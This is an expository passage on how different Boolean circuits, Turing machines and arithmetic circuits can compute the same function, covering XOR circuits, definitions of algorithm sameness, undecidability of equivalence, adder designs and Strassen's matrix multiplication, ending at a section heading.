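# Different Circuits and Machines That Compute the Same Function

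## What it means for two circuits or machines to differ but compute the same function

Two devices that compute the same function can work differently inside. One calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up stored products, but a person who only presses the keys and reads the display sees no difference. Computer scientists call such devices functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input in a stated set. Chip designers rely on this equivalence when they replace a circuit with a faster one, as do compiler writers when a compiler rewrites a program. If two methods produce identical outputs, the outputs alone cannot show which method a device uses, and some systems, such as trained neural networks, have no designer who could explain it.

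### Functions, algorithms and implementations

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. An implementation is a particular circuit, machine or network that computes a function. An algorithm is the step-by-step method that an implementation follows, so it is more abstract than the implementation but more specific than the function. Functions and implementations have exact definitions, but algorithms have none that everyone accepts.

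*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (Sohail and Ali, 2025) gives an extreme example of how programs that compute the same function can differ in method. One program tries all whole numbers n and x below 10,000, keeps the cases where 2ⁿ − 7 = x², and returns the largest x it finds. Another just returns 181. Both return 181, so they compute the same function, but hardly anyone would say they use the same algorithm.

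A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops, with a fixed number of input bits, and it can be small enough to inspect completely. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A sub-circuit is any part of the circuit that computes an intermediate result.

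Take XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Here are two ways to build it:

- the not-both circuit: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- the two-case circuit: (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

The truth table lists all four inputs, with the main intermediate results of each circuit.

| a | b | a OR b (not-both) | a AND b (not-both) | a AND NOT b (two-case) | NOT a AND b (two-case) | Output of either circuit |
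|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The not-both circuit has four gates and the two-case circuit has five, but many theorists don't count NOT gates, which leaves three in each. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) works with both conventions and starts from Claus-Peter Schnorr's 1974 theorem that the XOR of n bits needs at least 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates. The XOR of two bits therefore needs at least three, so both circuits are as small as possible when NOT gates aren't counted.

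A Turing machine has a finite table of rules, a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A single machine can handle inputs of every length. To compute XOR on any number of bits (the output is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1), a machine needs little more than two states, because it can move along the tape and switch state at each 1.

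A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a single circuit cannot handle inputs of every length as a machine can. To compare circuits with machines, theorists use a circuit family, a sequence with one Boolean circuit for each input length n. A family is uniform if a single fixed program can write out the n-th circuit when given n. A family can fail this condition even if each of its circuits is trivial. For example, the n-th circuit could ignore its input and always output 1 if the n-th Turing machine in some standard list eventually halts, or always output 0 if that machine runs forever. No program can write out this family, because no program can decide in general which machines halt.

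Many uniform circuit families compute XOR. A chain of n − 1 copies of the not-both circuit, with each output feeding into the next copy, computes the XOR of n bits. A chain of two-case circuits does the same. The two families compute the same function at every input length because their building blocks give the same output on all four possible inputs.

### Trivial and substantive differences

Most differences between implementations of the same function are trivial. Circuits that differ only in the names of their gates are isomorphic, meaning that their parts can be matched one-to-one in a way that preserves what each part does and how the parts connect. Padding is nearly as trivial. It adds parts that don't affect the output, such as two NOT gates in a row, which cancel out, or unreachable states in a Turing machine. Since there is no limit to such additions, every computable function has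 infinitely many machines that compute it.

Carmosino and colleagues had to deal with padding before they could count smallest circuits. If NOT gates don't count toward a circuit's size, adding double negations gives every function infinitely many smallest circuits. So they put each circuit into a normal form, using a short list of rewriting rules such as "1 AND g becomes g" and "NOT NOT g becomes g". In normal form, no rule applies and every gate has a path to the output.

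These cleanup rules do not merge the two XOR circuits, because both are already in normal form. The rules therefore don't produce a canonical form, meaning one standard representative for all implementations of the same function. A truth table is a canonical form of sorts, but it is unique because it leaves out how each circuit computes the function.

The two XOR circuits still differ in their intermediate results. In the not-both circuit, one gate detects that at least one bit is 1 and another detects that both are. The two-case circuit instead has one gate for "a alone" and another for "b alone". Apart from the output, no gate in one circuit, including the NOT gates, takes the same values as any gate in the other. This kind of difference is worth calling substantive because renaming cannot remove it.

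A function can have several different smallest circuits, and XOR does. Carmosino and colleagues proved that, when NOT gates are not counted, every smallest circuit for the XOR of n bits is a tree of n − 1 blocks, each computing the XOR of two bits or its negation. (Yu. A. Kombarov proved a similar result in 2011 for the convention that counts NOT gates.) The shape of the tree can vary. For four bits, one can compute a XOR b and c XOR d separately and then combine them, or take the bits in one at a time. Both designs use nine AND and OR gates, but only the first computes c XOR d, and only the second computes the XOR of a, b and c. Each block can also use either the not-both or the two-case design. Of the functions with known lower bounds that Carmosino and colleagues list, XOR is the only one whose smallest circuits anyone has fully described.

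### From equal outputs to isomorphism

Functional equivalence is the loosest relation between two implementations, since it compares only their outputs, while isomorphism is the strictest, since it compares every part and wire. A useful relation in between compares responses to interventions, which change an internal value during a computation to see the effect on the output. Two implementations respond alike if their parts can be matched so that forcing any matched parts to the same value makes both implementations produce the same output on any given input.

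The XOR circuits fail this test. Forcing the gate for "a alone" to 0 in the two-case circuit makes the output 1 only when b is 1 and a is 0, so swapping a and b can now change the output. No intervention on the gates of the not-both circuit can have that effect, because swapping a and b never changes the output of any of those gates, so nothing in that circuit can correspond to the gate for "a alone".

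Padding shows how this relation differs from isomorphism. Adding two NOT gates in a row after the OR gate of the not-both circuit produces a circuit with more gates, so it is not isomorphic to the original, but each original gate still has a partner that responds in the same way. However, the relation depends on which parts are required to have a partner. If only the output needs one, the relation becomes functional equivalence, and if every gate needs one, padding counts as a difference again. Deciding which parts need partners is even harder for a neural network trained on XOR, where nobody chose the parts and thousands of explanations can pass the test.

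For ordinary software, Sohail and Ali rank four kinds of equivalence from loosest to strictest: equal outputs, equal compiled instructions, equal syntax trees, and identical text. Renaming a variable breaks only the last. Changing a² + b² to b² + a² breaks all of them except equal outputs. Comparing compiled instructions therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless swap from a new method, which suggests that these relations track how a program is written more than how it works.

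*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) comes closer to capturing how a program works by treating an algorithm as a set of execution traces, the step-by-step records of its runs. Under that definition, two differently written programs for the identity function on Booleans express the same algorithm. Traces record only what happened in a run, while an intervention also tests what would have happened if a value had been different.

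### Why "the same algorithm" has no single definition

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that would hold between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely compute the same function. An equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that the relation Shore asked for does not exist.

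Part of their case is that competent people disagree about whether two algorithms are the same. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The version in most textbooks divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. For 21 and 6, the division version goes to 6 and 3 in one step and then stops with the answer 3. The subtraction version passes through 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3. The subtraction version takes more steps, but a child who cannot divide can carry it out. Mathematicians still call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

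Moving to a lower level of description does not settle the dispute, because the answer can depend on which language is chosen. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the version that divides and the version that subtracts can become the same program.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on one's purpose. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. One can store the whole intermediate text, or store none of it and recompute each character whenever the second program needs it. In the example that Blass and colleagues work through, storing takes linear time but a lot of memory, and recomputing takes very little memory but quadratic time. An engineer working on a small device has to treat these as different algorithms, but with short inputs and a large computer, the choice is an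 implementation detail.

Their argument about transitivity starts from the way Blass sorts exam papers. He divides the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time into their places, then merges the sorted stacks in pairs until one is left. This procedure is mergesort if each small stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds the whole pile. Raising the minimum stack size by one seems a minor adjustment, so each procedure in the series seems to be the same algorithm as the next. Transitivity would then make mergesort and insertion sort the same algorithm, which few people would accept.

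One can avoid this problem by treating each stack size as a different algorithm. That is consistent, but it splits what everybody regards as one method into dozens. Udi Boker made a related suggestion to Blass and colleagues, that two algorithms should count as the same when they have the same states, starting states and steps from each state to the next. They replied that this is too strict because it separates the versions of Euclid's algorithm, which people can reasonably regard as one algorithm.

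The argument seems right against an all-purpose relation. It does not apply to a relation defined for a stated purpose, and Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to be of this kind. For Boolean circuits, "computes the same intermediate results" is precise, though it will not match everyone's use of the word "algorithm".

If a yes-or-no relation fails, a measure of distance might do better. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, constructs one out of program transformers. A transformer is a program that rewrites other programs and must preserve the function of every program it receives, not only of the pair under comparison. To get from program i to program j, apply a chain of transformers s₁, …, sₙ. The cost of the chain is that of its most complicated member, where K(s) is the length of the shortest description of s, and the distance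 is the cost of the cheapest chain:

d(i, j) = min over chains from i to j of max K(sₘ)

Renaming variables takes a short transformer, so it covers almost no distance. But Doubrovinski proves that distances between programs for the same function have no upper limit. Tiny edits can turn program i into program j by copying j into i as an inactive comment, character by character, and then flipping a switch that makes j active. This doesn't limit the distance, because a transformer that flips such switches preserves every program's function only if it can determine when the active and inactive parts compute the same function, and no short general procedure can do that.

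The measure has two practical weaknesses. Nobody can compute it, or even approximate it in general. It also cannot exceed the combined description lengths of the two programs by more than a small term, because a program that converts one into the other can simply contain both. Insertion sort and mergesort each fit into a few lines, so the measure always places them close together, however different their methods.

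Sohail and Ali's measure, EMOC, is less general but can be computed. It turns a program into a list of numbers that reflect its outputs, the growth of its memory use and running time, and the primitive operations it uses. On sorting programs from a collection of 350 Python implementations, automatic grouping by these numbers matched the human labels with 79.1 per cent accuracy. EMOC is useful for finding near-copies, but it measures resources more than method. Counting operations would barely distinguish the two XOR circuits, because each uses one OR gate and two AND gates, and their gate counts differ only in the number of NOT gates.

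### How hard it is to check equivalence

Trying every input always determines whether two Boolean circuits compute the same function. With n input bits, this takes 2ⁿ tests. XOR on two bits needs four. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers needs 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

Shortcuts for testing equivalence exist for many practical circuits, but no known method is fast for all of them. The problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a "no" answer has a short proof (one input on which the circuits disagree) and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with this feature. If both circuits receive the same inputs and an XOR gate joins their outputs, the combined circuit outputs 1 exactly when the two disagree, so they are equivalent if no input makes it output 1. Also, a circuit can output 1 for some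 input exactly when it differs from a circuit that always outputs 0. Deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is a standard NP-complete problem, so a fast general test of equivalence would prove that P = NP, which remains an open question.

Until recently, many researchers would have made a stronger claim about the difficulty of checking circuit equivalence, based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem about satisfying many small constraints at once, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, which prompted the post "The Exponential Time Refutation" on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time for n variables, which is less than exponential but still far from fast. The standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT also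 uses a variable for every gate, so for a circuit with many more gates than inputs, the new method may be no faster than trying all 2ᵏ settings of the circuit's k inputs. Circuit equivalence is still coNP-complete, since that result never depended on the hypothesis.

A problem that is hard in general can have easy special cases. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) gives an algorithm for testing a circuit with exactly 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates that is claimed to compute the XOR of n bits. If the circuit is wrong, the algorithm quickly finds an input on which it fails. It sets one input bit to a constant and simplifies the circuit. Because the form of every smallest XOR circuit is known, the algorithm can recognise when the simplified circuit is correct. The error must then occur when that bit has the opposite value, so the algorithm goes back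 and tries that value. For 32 bits, it works through a circuit of 93 such gates, whereas blind testing might need over four billion inputs. The method relies on a complete description of the correct circuits, which is rarely available.

Trying every input doesn't work for Turing machines, because there are infinitely many inputs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, rules out any other general method. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. "Computes XOR" is one such property.

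No procedure can decide for every machine whether it computes XOR. Given any machine M and input w, we can build a new machine that runs M on w, ignores the result, and then computes the XOR of its own input. The new machine computes XOR if M halts on w, and otherwise never produces an output. A procedure that recognised every XOR machine would therefore decide whether M halts on w, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all machines. Doubrovinski notes that no procedure can even list all the programs that compute a given function, so no search is guaranteed to eventually confirm every true case of equivalence.

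We can still prove that some pairs of machines or circuit families are equivalent. For example, the two XOR families above are equivalent at every length because their blocks are equivalent.

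## Adding binary numbers: two circuit designs at every input length

Binary addition works like the addition children learn at school. You add each column, starting at the right, and carry a 1 to the next column when the total is too big for a single digit. Carrying is the slow part, because the leftmost digit of the sum can depend on the rightmost column, as in 0111 + 0001 = 1000. The textbook chapter *Datapath Subsystems* quotes Charles Babbage, who recalled in 1864 that his search for a better carrying mechanism for the Difference Engine had led to "almost endless drawings". Chip designers now have many adders to choose from. Two of the best known, the ripple-carry adder and the Kogge–Stone adder, compute the same sums in different ways.

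### Carrying column by column, or merging spans

Number the columns from the right, so that a₁ and b₁ are the lowest bits of the two numbers. Both adders begin by computing two signals for each column i:

- pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ ("propagate")
- gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ ("generate")

If both bits are 1, the column generates a carry whatever happens to its right. If exactly one bit is 1, the column propagates, meaning that it sends a carry on only if it receives one. Write cᵢ for the carry into column i, and suppose that nothing is carried into column 1. The rest of the calculation is then

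cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

sᵢ = pᵢ XOR cᵢ

where sᵢ is a digit of the sum and the last carry is its top digit. The ripple-carry adder follows these formulas literally, from right to left. It needs two gates for the first column and five for every other column.

Peter Kogge and Harold Stone published the idea behind the other adder in 1973. Their method works with spans of neighbouring columns. Like a single column, a span can generate a carry by itself or propagate one from its right end to its left. Held and Spirkl (2015), in *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two*, give the rule for merging a span that has signals (p, g) with the span to its right, which has signals (p′, g′):

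(p, g) ∘ (p′, g′) = (p AND p′, g OR (p AND g′))

The merged span generates a carry if its left part does, or if its right part does and its left part propagates it. This operation is associative, so a designer can merge neighbouring spans in any order. For three neighbouring spans, either order gives the generate signal g OR (p AND g′) OR (p AND p′ AND g″). Adders that merge spans this way are called prefix adders. The ripple-carry adder extends one span by a column at a time, while the Kogge–Stone adder merges spans all along the number at once and doubles their length in each round.

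### Gate by gate up to three columns

In the counts that follow, XOR is a single gate, although it takes four gates to build from AND, OR and NOT.

With one column, both adders consist of the gates for p₁ and g₁, which are the two digits of the sum. With two columns, both have four gates for the p and g signals, two for c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁), and one for s₂ = p₂ XOR g₁. The two-column circuits are isomorphic, with seven gates and a depth of 3.

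The ripple-carry and Kogge–Stone adders first differ at three columns. The Kogge–Stone adder merges columns 2 and 3 into a span, with a generate signal G₂₃ and a propagate signal P₂₃ that the ripple-carry adder does not have.

| Signal | Ripple-carry | Kogge–Stone |
|---|---|---|
| c₂ | g₁ | g₁ |
| c₃ | g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) | g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) |
| G₂₃ | – | g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) |
| P₂₃ | – | p₃ AND p₂ |
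| c₄ | g₃ OR (p₃ AND c₃) | G₂₃ OR (P₂₃ AND g₁) |

The circuits have ten gates in common: six for the p and g signals, two for c₃, and two for the sum digits s₂ and s₃. Computing c₄ takes two more gates in the ripple-carry adder, for a total of 12, and five more in the Kogge–Stone adder, for a total of 15. The ripple-carry adder has depth 5, because its longest path runs from g₁ through an AND and an OR to c₃, then through another AND and OR to c₄. The Kogge–Stone adder has depth 4, because G₂₃ and (P₂₃ AND g₁) are both available at depth 3 and one more gate gives c₄.

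In binary, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101. Column 1 generates a carry, and columns 2 and 3 propagate it. In the ripple-carry adder, c₂, c₃ and c₄ become 1 one after the other. In the Kogge–Stone adder, G₂₃ is 0 because columns 2 and 3 generate no carry, but P₂₃ and g₁ are both 1, so c₄ is 1. Both adders output 1000, or 8.

Both circuits have a gate for c₃, and the two gates agree on all 64 possible inputs, but an intervention shows that they have different roles. If someone forces c₃ to 1 while the adders are computing 4 + 0, the two outputs differ. The ripple-carry adder uses c₃ for both the third digit and the next carry, so its output changes from 4 to 8, as if a carry worth 4 had arrived. In the Kogge–Stone adder, c₄ does not depend on c₃, so only the third digit changes, and the output is 0. Recording every gate's value during ordinary runs would not have revealed this difference.

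### What speed and size reveal

For n columns, the ripple-carry adder has 5n − 3 gates and a depth of 2n − 1. When n is a power of two, the Kogge–Stone adder has 3n log₂ n − n + 3 gates and a depth of 2 log₂ n + 1, if one leaves out signals that no later gate uses. (Held and Spirkl give its size as 4n log₂ n, but they also count repeaters, which are gates that merely pass a signal on.)

| Columns | Ripple-carry gates | Ripple-carry depth | Kogge–Stone gates | Kogge–Stone depth |
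|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 | 23 | 5 |
| 8 | 37 | 15 | 67 | 7 |
| 32 | 157 | 63 | 451 | 11 |
| 64 | 317 | 127 | 1,091 | 13 |

Designers commonly use depth as a rough measure of delay, and size as a measure of the space and power a circuit needs. By these measures, a 64-bit Kogge–Stone adder is almost ten times as fast as a ripple-carry adder and more than three times as large.

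Some of this extra size is unavoidable. *A note on the depth of optimal fanout-bounded prefix circuits* (2025) states a known limit on all circuits that work by merging spans. For N columns, the number of merging operations plus the depth, also counted in operations, is at least 2N − 2, which is 62 for 32 columns. The ripple-carry adder meets this limit exactly, with 31 operations at a depth of 31. A depth of 5 requires at least 57 operations, and the Kogge–Stone adder uses 129. One benefit of its extra operations is low fan-out. Each merged span feeds at most two further merges, which helps because a real chip slows down when one signal feeds many gates.

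Even if the circuit is sealed, an observer can distinguish the designs by timing adders of several lengths. Doubling the number of columns roughly doubles the delay of a ripple-carry adder but adds only two levels of gates to a Kogge–Stone adder. Timing one adder on different inputs can also help, because the delay of a ripple-carry adder depends on how far a carry has to travel. Such an adder settles much sooner on 1 + 0 than on 1 + 1111…1.

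Measuring an adder's delay can rule out designs more easily than it can identify one. If a 64-bit adder settles within 20 gate delays even when a carry crosses every column, it can't be a ripple-carry adder. But a slow adder might be a Kogge–Stone adder with added repeaters, and the delay may not be visible at all if the chip reads results only at clock ticks. Many designs also have logarithmic delay. Jack Sklansky's 1960 design has as few rounds of merging as Kogge–Stone and about half as many operations, but one of its signals feeds about n/2 gates. Richard Brent and H. T. Kung's design has low fan-out and a size that grows only linearly, but about twice the depth.

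Held and Spirkl report that an adder built by merging spans in this way needs a depth of more than 1.44 log₂ n − 1, so none of these adders would suit a use that requires extreme speed. Their own adder computes propagate and generate signals in separate networks, and its depth approaches log₂ n as n grows. No design can do much better, because the top digit of the sum depends on all 2n input bits, and the output of a circuit of depth d made of two-input gates can depend on at most 2ᵈ. The depth must therefore be at least log₂ n + 1.

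### The lookup table

An adder can store every answer in advance instead of computing carries. For two 3-bit numbers, this takes a table of 64 rows with four bits each. For two 32-bit numbers, it takes 2⁶⁴ rows of 33 bits, or about 76 billion gigabytes.

Such a table, built from two-input gates, is slow as well as enormous. The circuit needs about seven levels of gates to detect which row matches the input, and another 63 to combine the roughly 2⁶³ rows in which a given output digit is 1. The total depth is about 70, slightly worse than the ripple-carry adder's 63.

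Most functions have no circuit much smaller than a lookup table. As Carmosino and colleagues recall, Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all Boolean functions of n bits need circuits with at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, which is not far below the size of a table. Addition is an exception because the same small rule applies in every column, and both adders use this rule to stay small. A lookup table for adding 32-bit numbers would give the same outputs as either adder, but it would be too large to fit on a chip.

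### Equal at every length, different from three columns on

The ripple-carry adders for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on form a circuit family, and so do the Kogge–Stone adders. Both families are uniform because a short program can print the n-th ripple-carry adder by looping over the columns, and another can print the n-th Kogge–Stone adder by looping over rounds and columns.

In the lecture slides *Arithmetic Circuits Adders*, Reineke proves by induction that the ripple-carry adder is correct at every length. A single full adder, the five-gate block for one column, adds that column correctly. If the circuit for n − 1 columns is correct, joining one more full adder to it gives a correct circuit for n columns. The Kogge–Stone adder is therefore also correct, because it computes the same carries by merging the same columns but grouping them differently, and merging is associative.

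From three columns on, the Kogge–Stone adder always has more gates than the ripple-carry adder, so the two circuits are never isomorphic again. Other pairs of families can behave differently. For example, a family could use the ripple-carry design up to 16 columns and the Kogge–Stone design beyond that. An engineer might want this because the ripple-carry design has fewer gates and is fast enough for short numbers. The family is still uniform, because the program that generates its circuits needs only one extra "if". Somebody who inspected every circuit up to 16 columns would find only ripple-carry adders and might reasonably, but wrongly, expect another at 17. Asking which design such a family uses makes sense only for a particular length.

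If a family can use either design at each length from three on, uncountably many families compute this one function. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument proves this. Given any list of these families, we can build a new one that uses the design the first family does not use at length 3, the design the second family does not use at length 4, and so on. The new family adds correctly at every length but differs from every family on the list, so no list is complete.

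Only countably many of these families are uniform, because each uniform family has a program that writes it out, and programs are finite strings of symbols, which can be listed in order of length. Almost all of the families therefore have no such program. One of these, built like the earlier non-uniform family of constant circuits, uses the ripple-carry design at length n if the n-th Turing machine eventually halts and the Kogge–Stone design otherwise. Every circuit in it is an ordinary adder, so the family computes addition, even though no program can determine which design it uses at every length.

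### Why no general test can confirm agreement at every length

Considering only uniform families removes these uncomputable choices, but whether two families agree at every input length is still undecidable in general. Rice's theorem already rules out a general equivalence test for Turing machines. Each circuit is finite, so trying every input settles whether two circuit families agree at any single length, but there are infinitely many lengths to check.

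They are not easier, and two very simple families are enough to prove it. Take any Turing machine M, started on a blank tape.

- Aₙ ignores its input and outputs 0.
- Bₙ ignores its input and outputs 1 if M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise.

Both families are uniform. A program can write out Bₙ by running M for n steps and then printing a circuit with the appropriate constant output. The families agree at every length if M never halts, but only at lengths below t if M halts after t steps. A procedure that could decide whether any two uniform families agree at every length could therefore decide whether any given machine halts, which no procedure can do.

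The same construction works for circuits that add. Let Aₙ be the ripple-carry adder, and let Bₙ be the same adder with its lowest output digit flipped if the Turing machine M halts within n steps. The circuits Bₙ add correctly at every input length exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could decide, for every uniform circuit family, whether it adds correctly at all lengths would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

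If two uniform families disagree on some input, testing every input of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on will eventually find a counterexample. But agreement at every length tested so far doesn't prove agreement at the remaining lengths, and the first disagreement can come late. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a Turing machine with only five working states that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The families built from it agree at more than 47 million lengths before they disagree. There is also no general formula for computing, from the programs for two families, how many lengths are enough to test, because it could be used to decide which machines halt, and no algorithm can do that.

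Engineers also meet this difficulty outside arithmetic. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) surveys the verification of systems that come in every size, and its examples include families of carry-lookahead adders, the class that contains Kogge–Stone. Esparza's undecidability argument uses a row of N identical small programs, each simulating one cell of a Turing machine's tape. If the machine halts, a large enough row will reproduce its whole run, and smaller rows will not. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes a variant in which n + 1 simple processes simulate n steps of a two-counter machine. In all these constructions, the n-th system is finite and easy to check, and the undecidability comes from having to decide correctness for every n.

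Testing finitely many sizes can be enough if one knows more about the family. Bloem and colleagues discuss cutoffs, sizes at or below which any error in a larger system also appears. E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi found cutoffs between 2 and 5, depending on the property being checked, for rings of processes that pass around a token carrying no information. If the token can carry a value, the problem becomes undecidable again.

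Ripple-carry adders have a cutoff of this kind. Suppose an unknown family repeats one fixed block in every column, and each block passes a single bit to the next. When a circuit from this family and a ripple-carry adder process the same input, the two bits they pass into each column can form only four combinations. If the same combination occurs twice before the circuits disagree, removing the columns in between gives a shorter input on which they still disagree. So if the circuits ever disagree, they do so on some input within the first four columns. Checking all inputs of up to four columns takes 340 additions, and if every answer is correct, the family adds correctly at every length. This proof depends on knowing that the family repeats one block and passes one bit, which cannot be established from the 340 answers.

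### Whether the smallest circuit is unique

For addition, requiring the smallest circuit settles the choice between the two designs in favor of the ripple-carry adder, which has 5n − 3 gates. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition*, by Goncharov, Kulikov and Levtsov, cites a theorem by N. P. Red'kin that any circuit of two-input gates needs at least that many to add two n-bit numbers.

But other adders are just as small as that one. In the formula for the next carry, gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ), the two parts are never both 1, because a column cannot both generate and propagate a carry. Replacing the OR gate with an XOR gate therefore never changes the result. A 32-bit ripple-carry adder has 31 such gates, and each can be either OR or XOR, so there are more than two billion smallest adders. They differ only slightly, since corresponding gates take the same value on every input and only an intervention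 could make their values differ.

The obvious circuit for counting how many of five bits are 1 uses full adders and half adders (the two-gate blocks for the first column) and takes 12 gates. Goncharov and colleagues show a circuit that does it with 11. Where the obvious circuit would handle two bits p and q, the smaller one partly works with p and p XOR q, so it does not contain all of the usual carry bits.

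Parity, the XOR of n bits, is a better test of uniqueness, because the theorem of Carmosino and colleagues covers all of the smallest parity circuits when NOT gates are free. Their proof starts from Schnorr's argument for the lower bound of 3(n − 1) gates. Setting one input bit to a suitable constant makes at least three gates redundant, and the remaining circuit computes the parity of the other n − 1 bits, or its negation. Repeating this step until one bit is left gives the bound.

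In a circuit of that size, setting a bit cannot remove more than three gates, because the remaining circuit would be smaller than Schnorr's bound. Carmosino and colleagues use this limit to determine how the gates connect. Each input must feed exactly two AND or OR gates. If it fed only one, some setting of the other bits would cut it off from the output, but parity depends on every bit. If it fed three or more, setting it could remove at least four gates. They then take a gate as far from the output as possible and show, case by case, that its two inputs also feed a second gate, and that both gates feed a third. These three gates form an XOR block. Setting one of the block's inputs removes the block and leaves a smallest circuit for parity on one fewer bit, to which the same argument applies.

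So every smallest circuit is a tree of XOR blocks, but there are many such trees. Carmosino and colleagues give the number of trees with labelled inputs as n! · Cₙ₋₁, where Cₙ₋₁ is a Catalan number, a standard count of tree shapes. This counts mirror images as different trees. The order of inputs makes no difference to an AND or OR gate, and if one ignores it, there are 1 · 3 · 5 · … · (2n − 3) trees, each with its own set of intermediate results. That is 3 trees for three bits, 15 for four and more than 34 million for ten. The choice of design within each block multiplies these numbers further.

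If NOT gates count toward a circuit's size, the not-both circuit is the only smallest circuit for two bits. For three bits there are again several, because any two of the bits can go first in the block structure that Kombarov described in *On minimal realizations of linear Boolean functions* (2012). If XOR is available as a single gate, any tree of n − 1 XOR gates is a smallest circuit for n bits, so the choice of tree remains.

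A chain and a balanced tree are equally large, but for 32 bits the chain is 31 blocks deep and the balanced tree only five. Choosing the shallowest of the smallest circuits rules out the chain but doesn't determine a single circuit, because the inputs can still be paired in three ways for four bits and in about 10²⁶ ways for 32.

We can always single out one smallest circuit by convention, for example by writing each one as a string of symbols and choosing the first in alphabetical order. However, this canonical form may be very hard to find. There is no known fast method even for computing the size of the smallest circuit from a function's truth table, and Carmosino and colleagues note that none exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The canonical form also depends only on the function, not on the particular circuit that computes it. Given a Kogge–Stone adder with three or more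 columns, the procedure would return a different circuit, with 5n − 3 gates.

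## Multiplying matrices: deciding when two methods are the same

The smallest circuits for addition and parity are not unique. For multiplying 2×2 matrices, the method with the fewest multiplications is unique if we treat methods that differ only by certain changes as the same. For 3×3 matrices, there are still tens of thousands of methods with the fewest known multiplications, even when we ignore the same changes. The circuits in this section are arithmetic rather than Boolean, so their wires carry numbers and their gates add, subtract or multiply.

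### Eight multiplications or seven

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and aᵢⱼ is the entry of matrix A in row i and column j. The schoolbook method finds each entry of the product C = AB by combining a row of A with a column of B:

- c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁
- c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
- c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁
- c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂

This takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1968 Volker Strassen set out to prove that no method could use fewer multiplications. According to *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* (Chiantini, Ikenmeyer and colleagues, 2016), he expected the proof to be difficult, so he tried 2×2 matrices first and found a method with seven. The table lists his products, with values for a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

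| Product | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 · 13 = 65 |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 · 5 = 35 |
| m₃ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 · (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 · 2 = 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 · 8 = 24 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 · 11 = 22 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) · 15 = −30 |

Sums and differences of these products give the answer:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
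- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅ = 22
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄ = 43
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50

The schoolbook method gives the same four numbers. Strassen's method works because unwanted terms cancel. For example, m₂ contains a₂₂b₁₁ and m₄ contains −a₂₂b₁₁, so the two terms cancel when m₂ and m₄ are added to get c₂₁. None of his seven products is one of the schoolbook's eight, and his method uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr, and separately Shmuel Winograd, proved in 1971 that six multiplications are not enough.

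### Which changes count as relabelling

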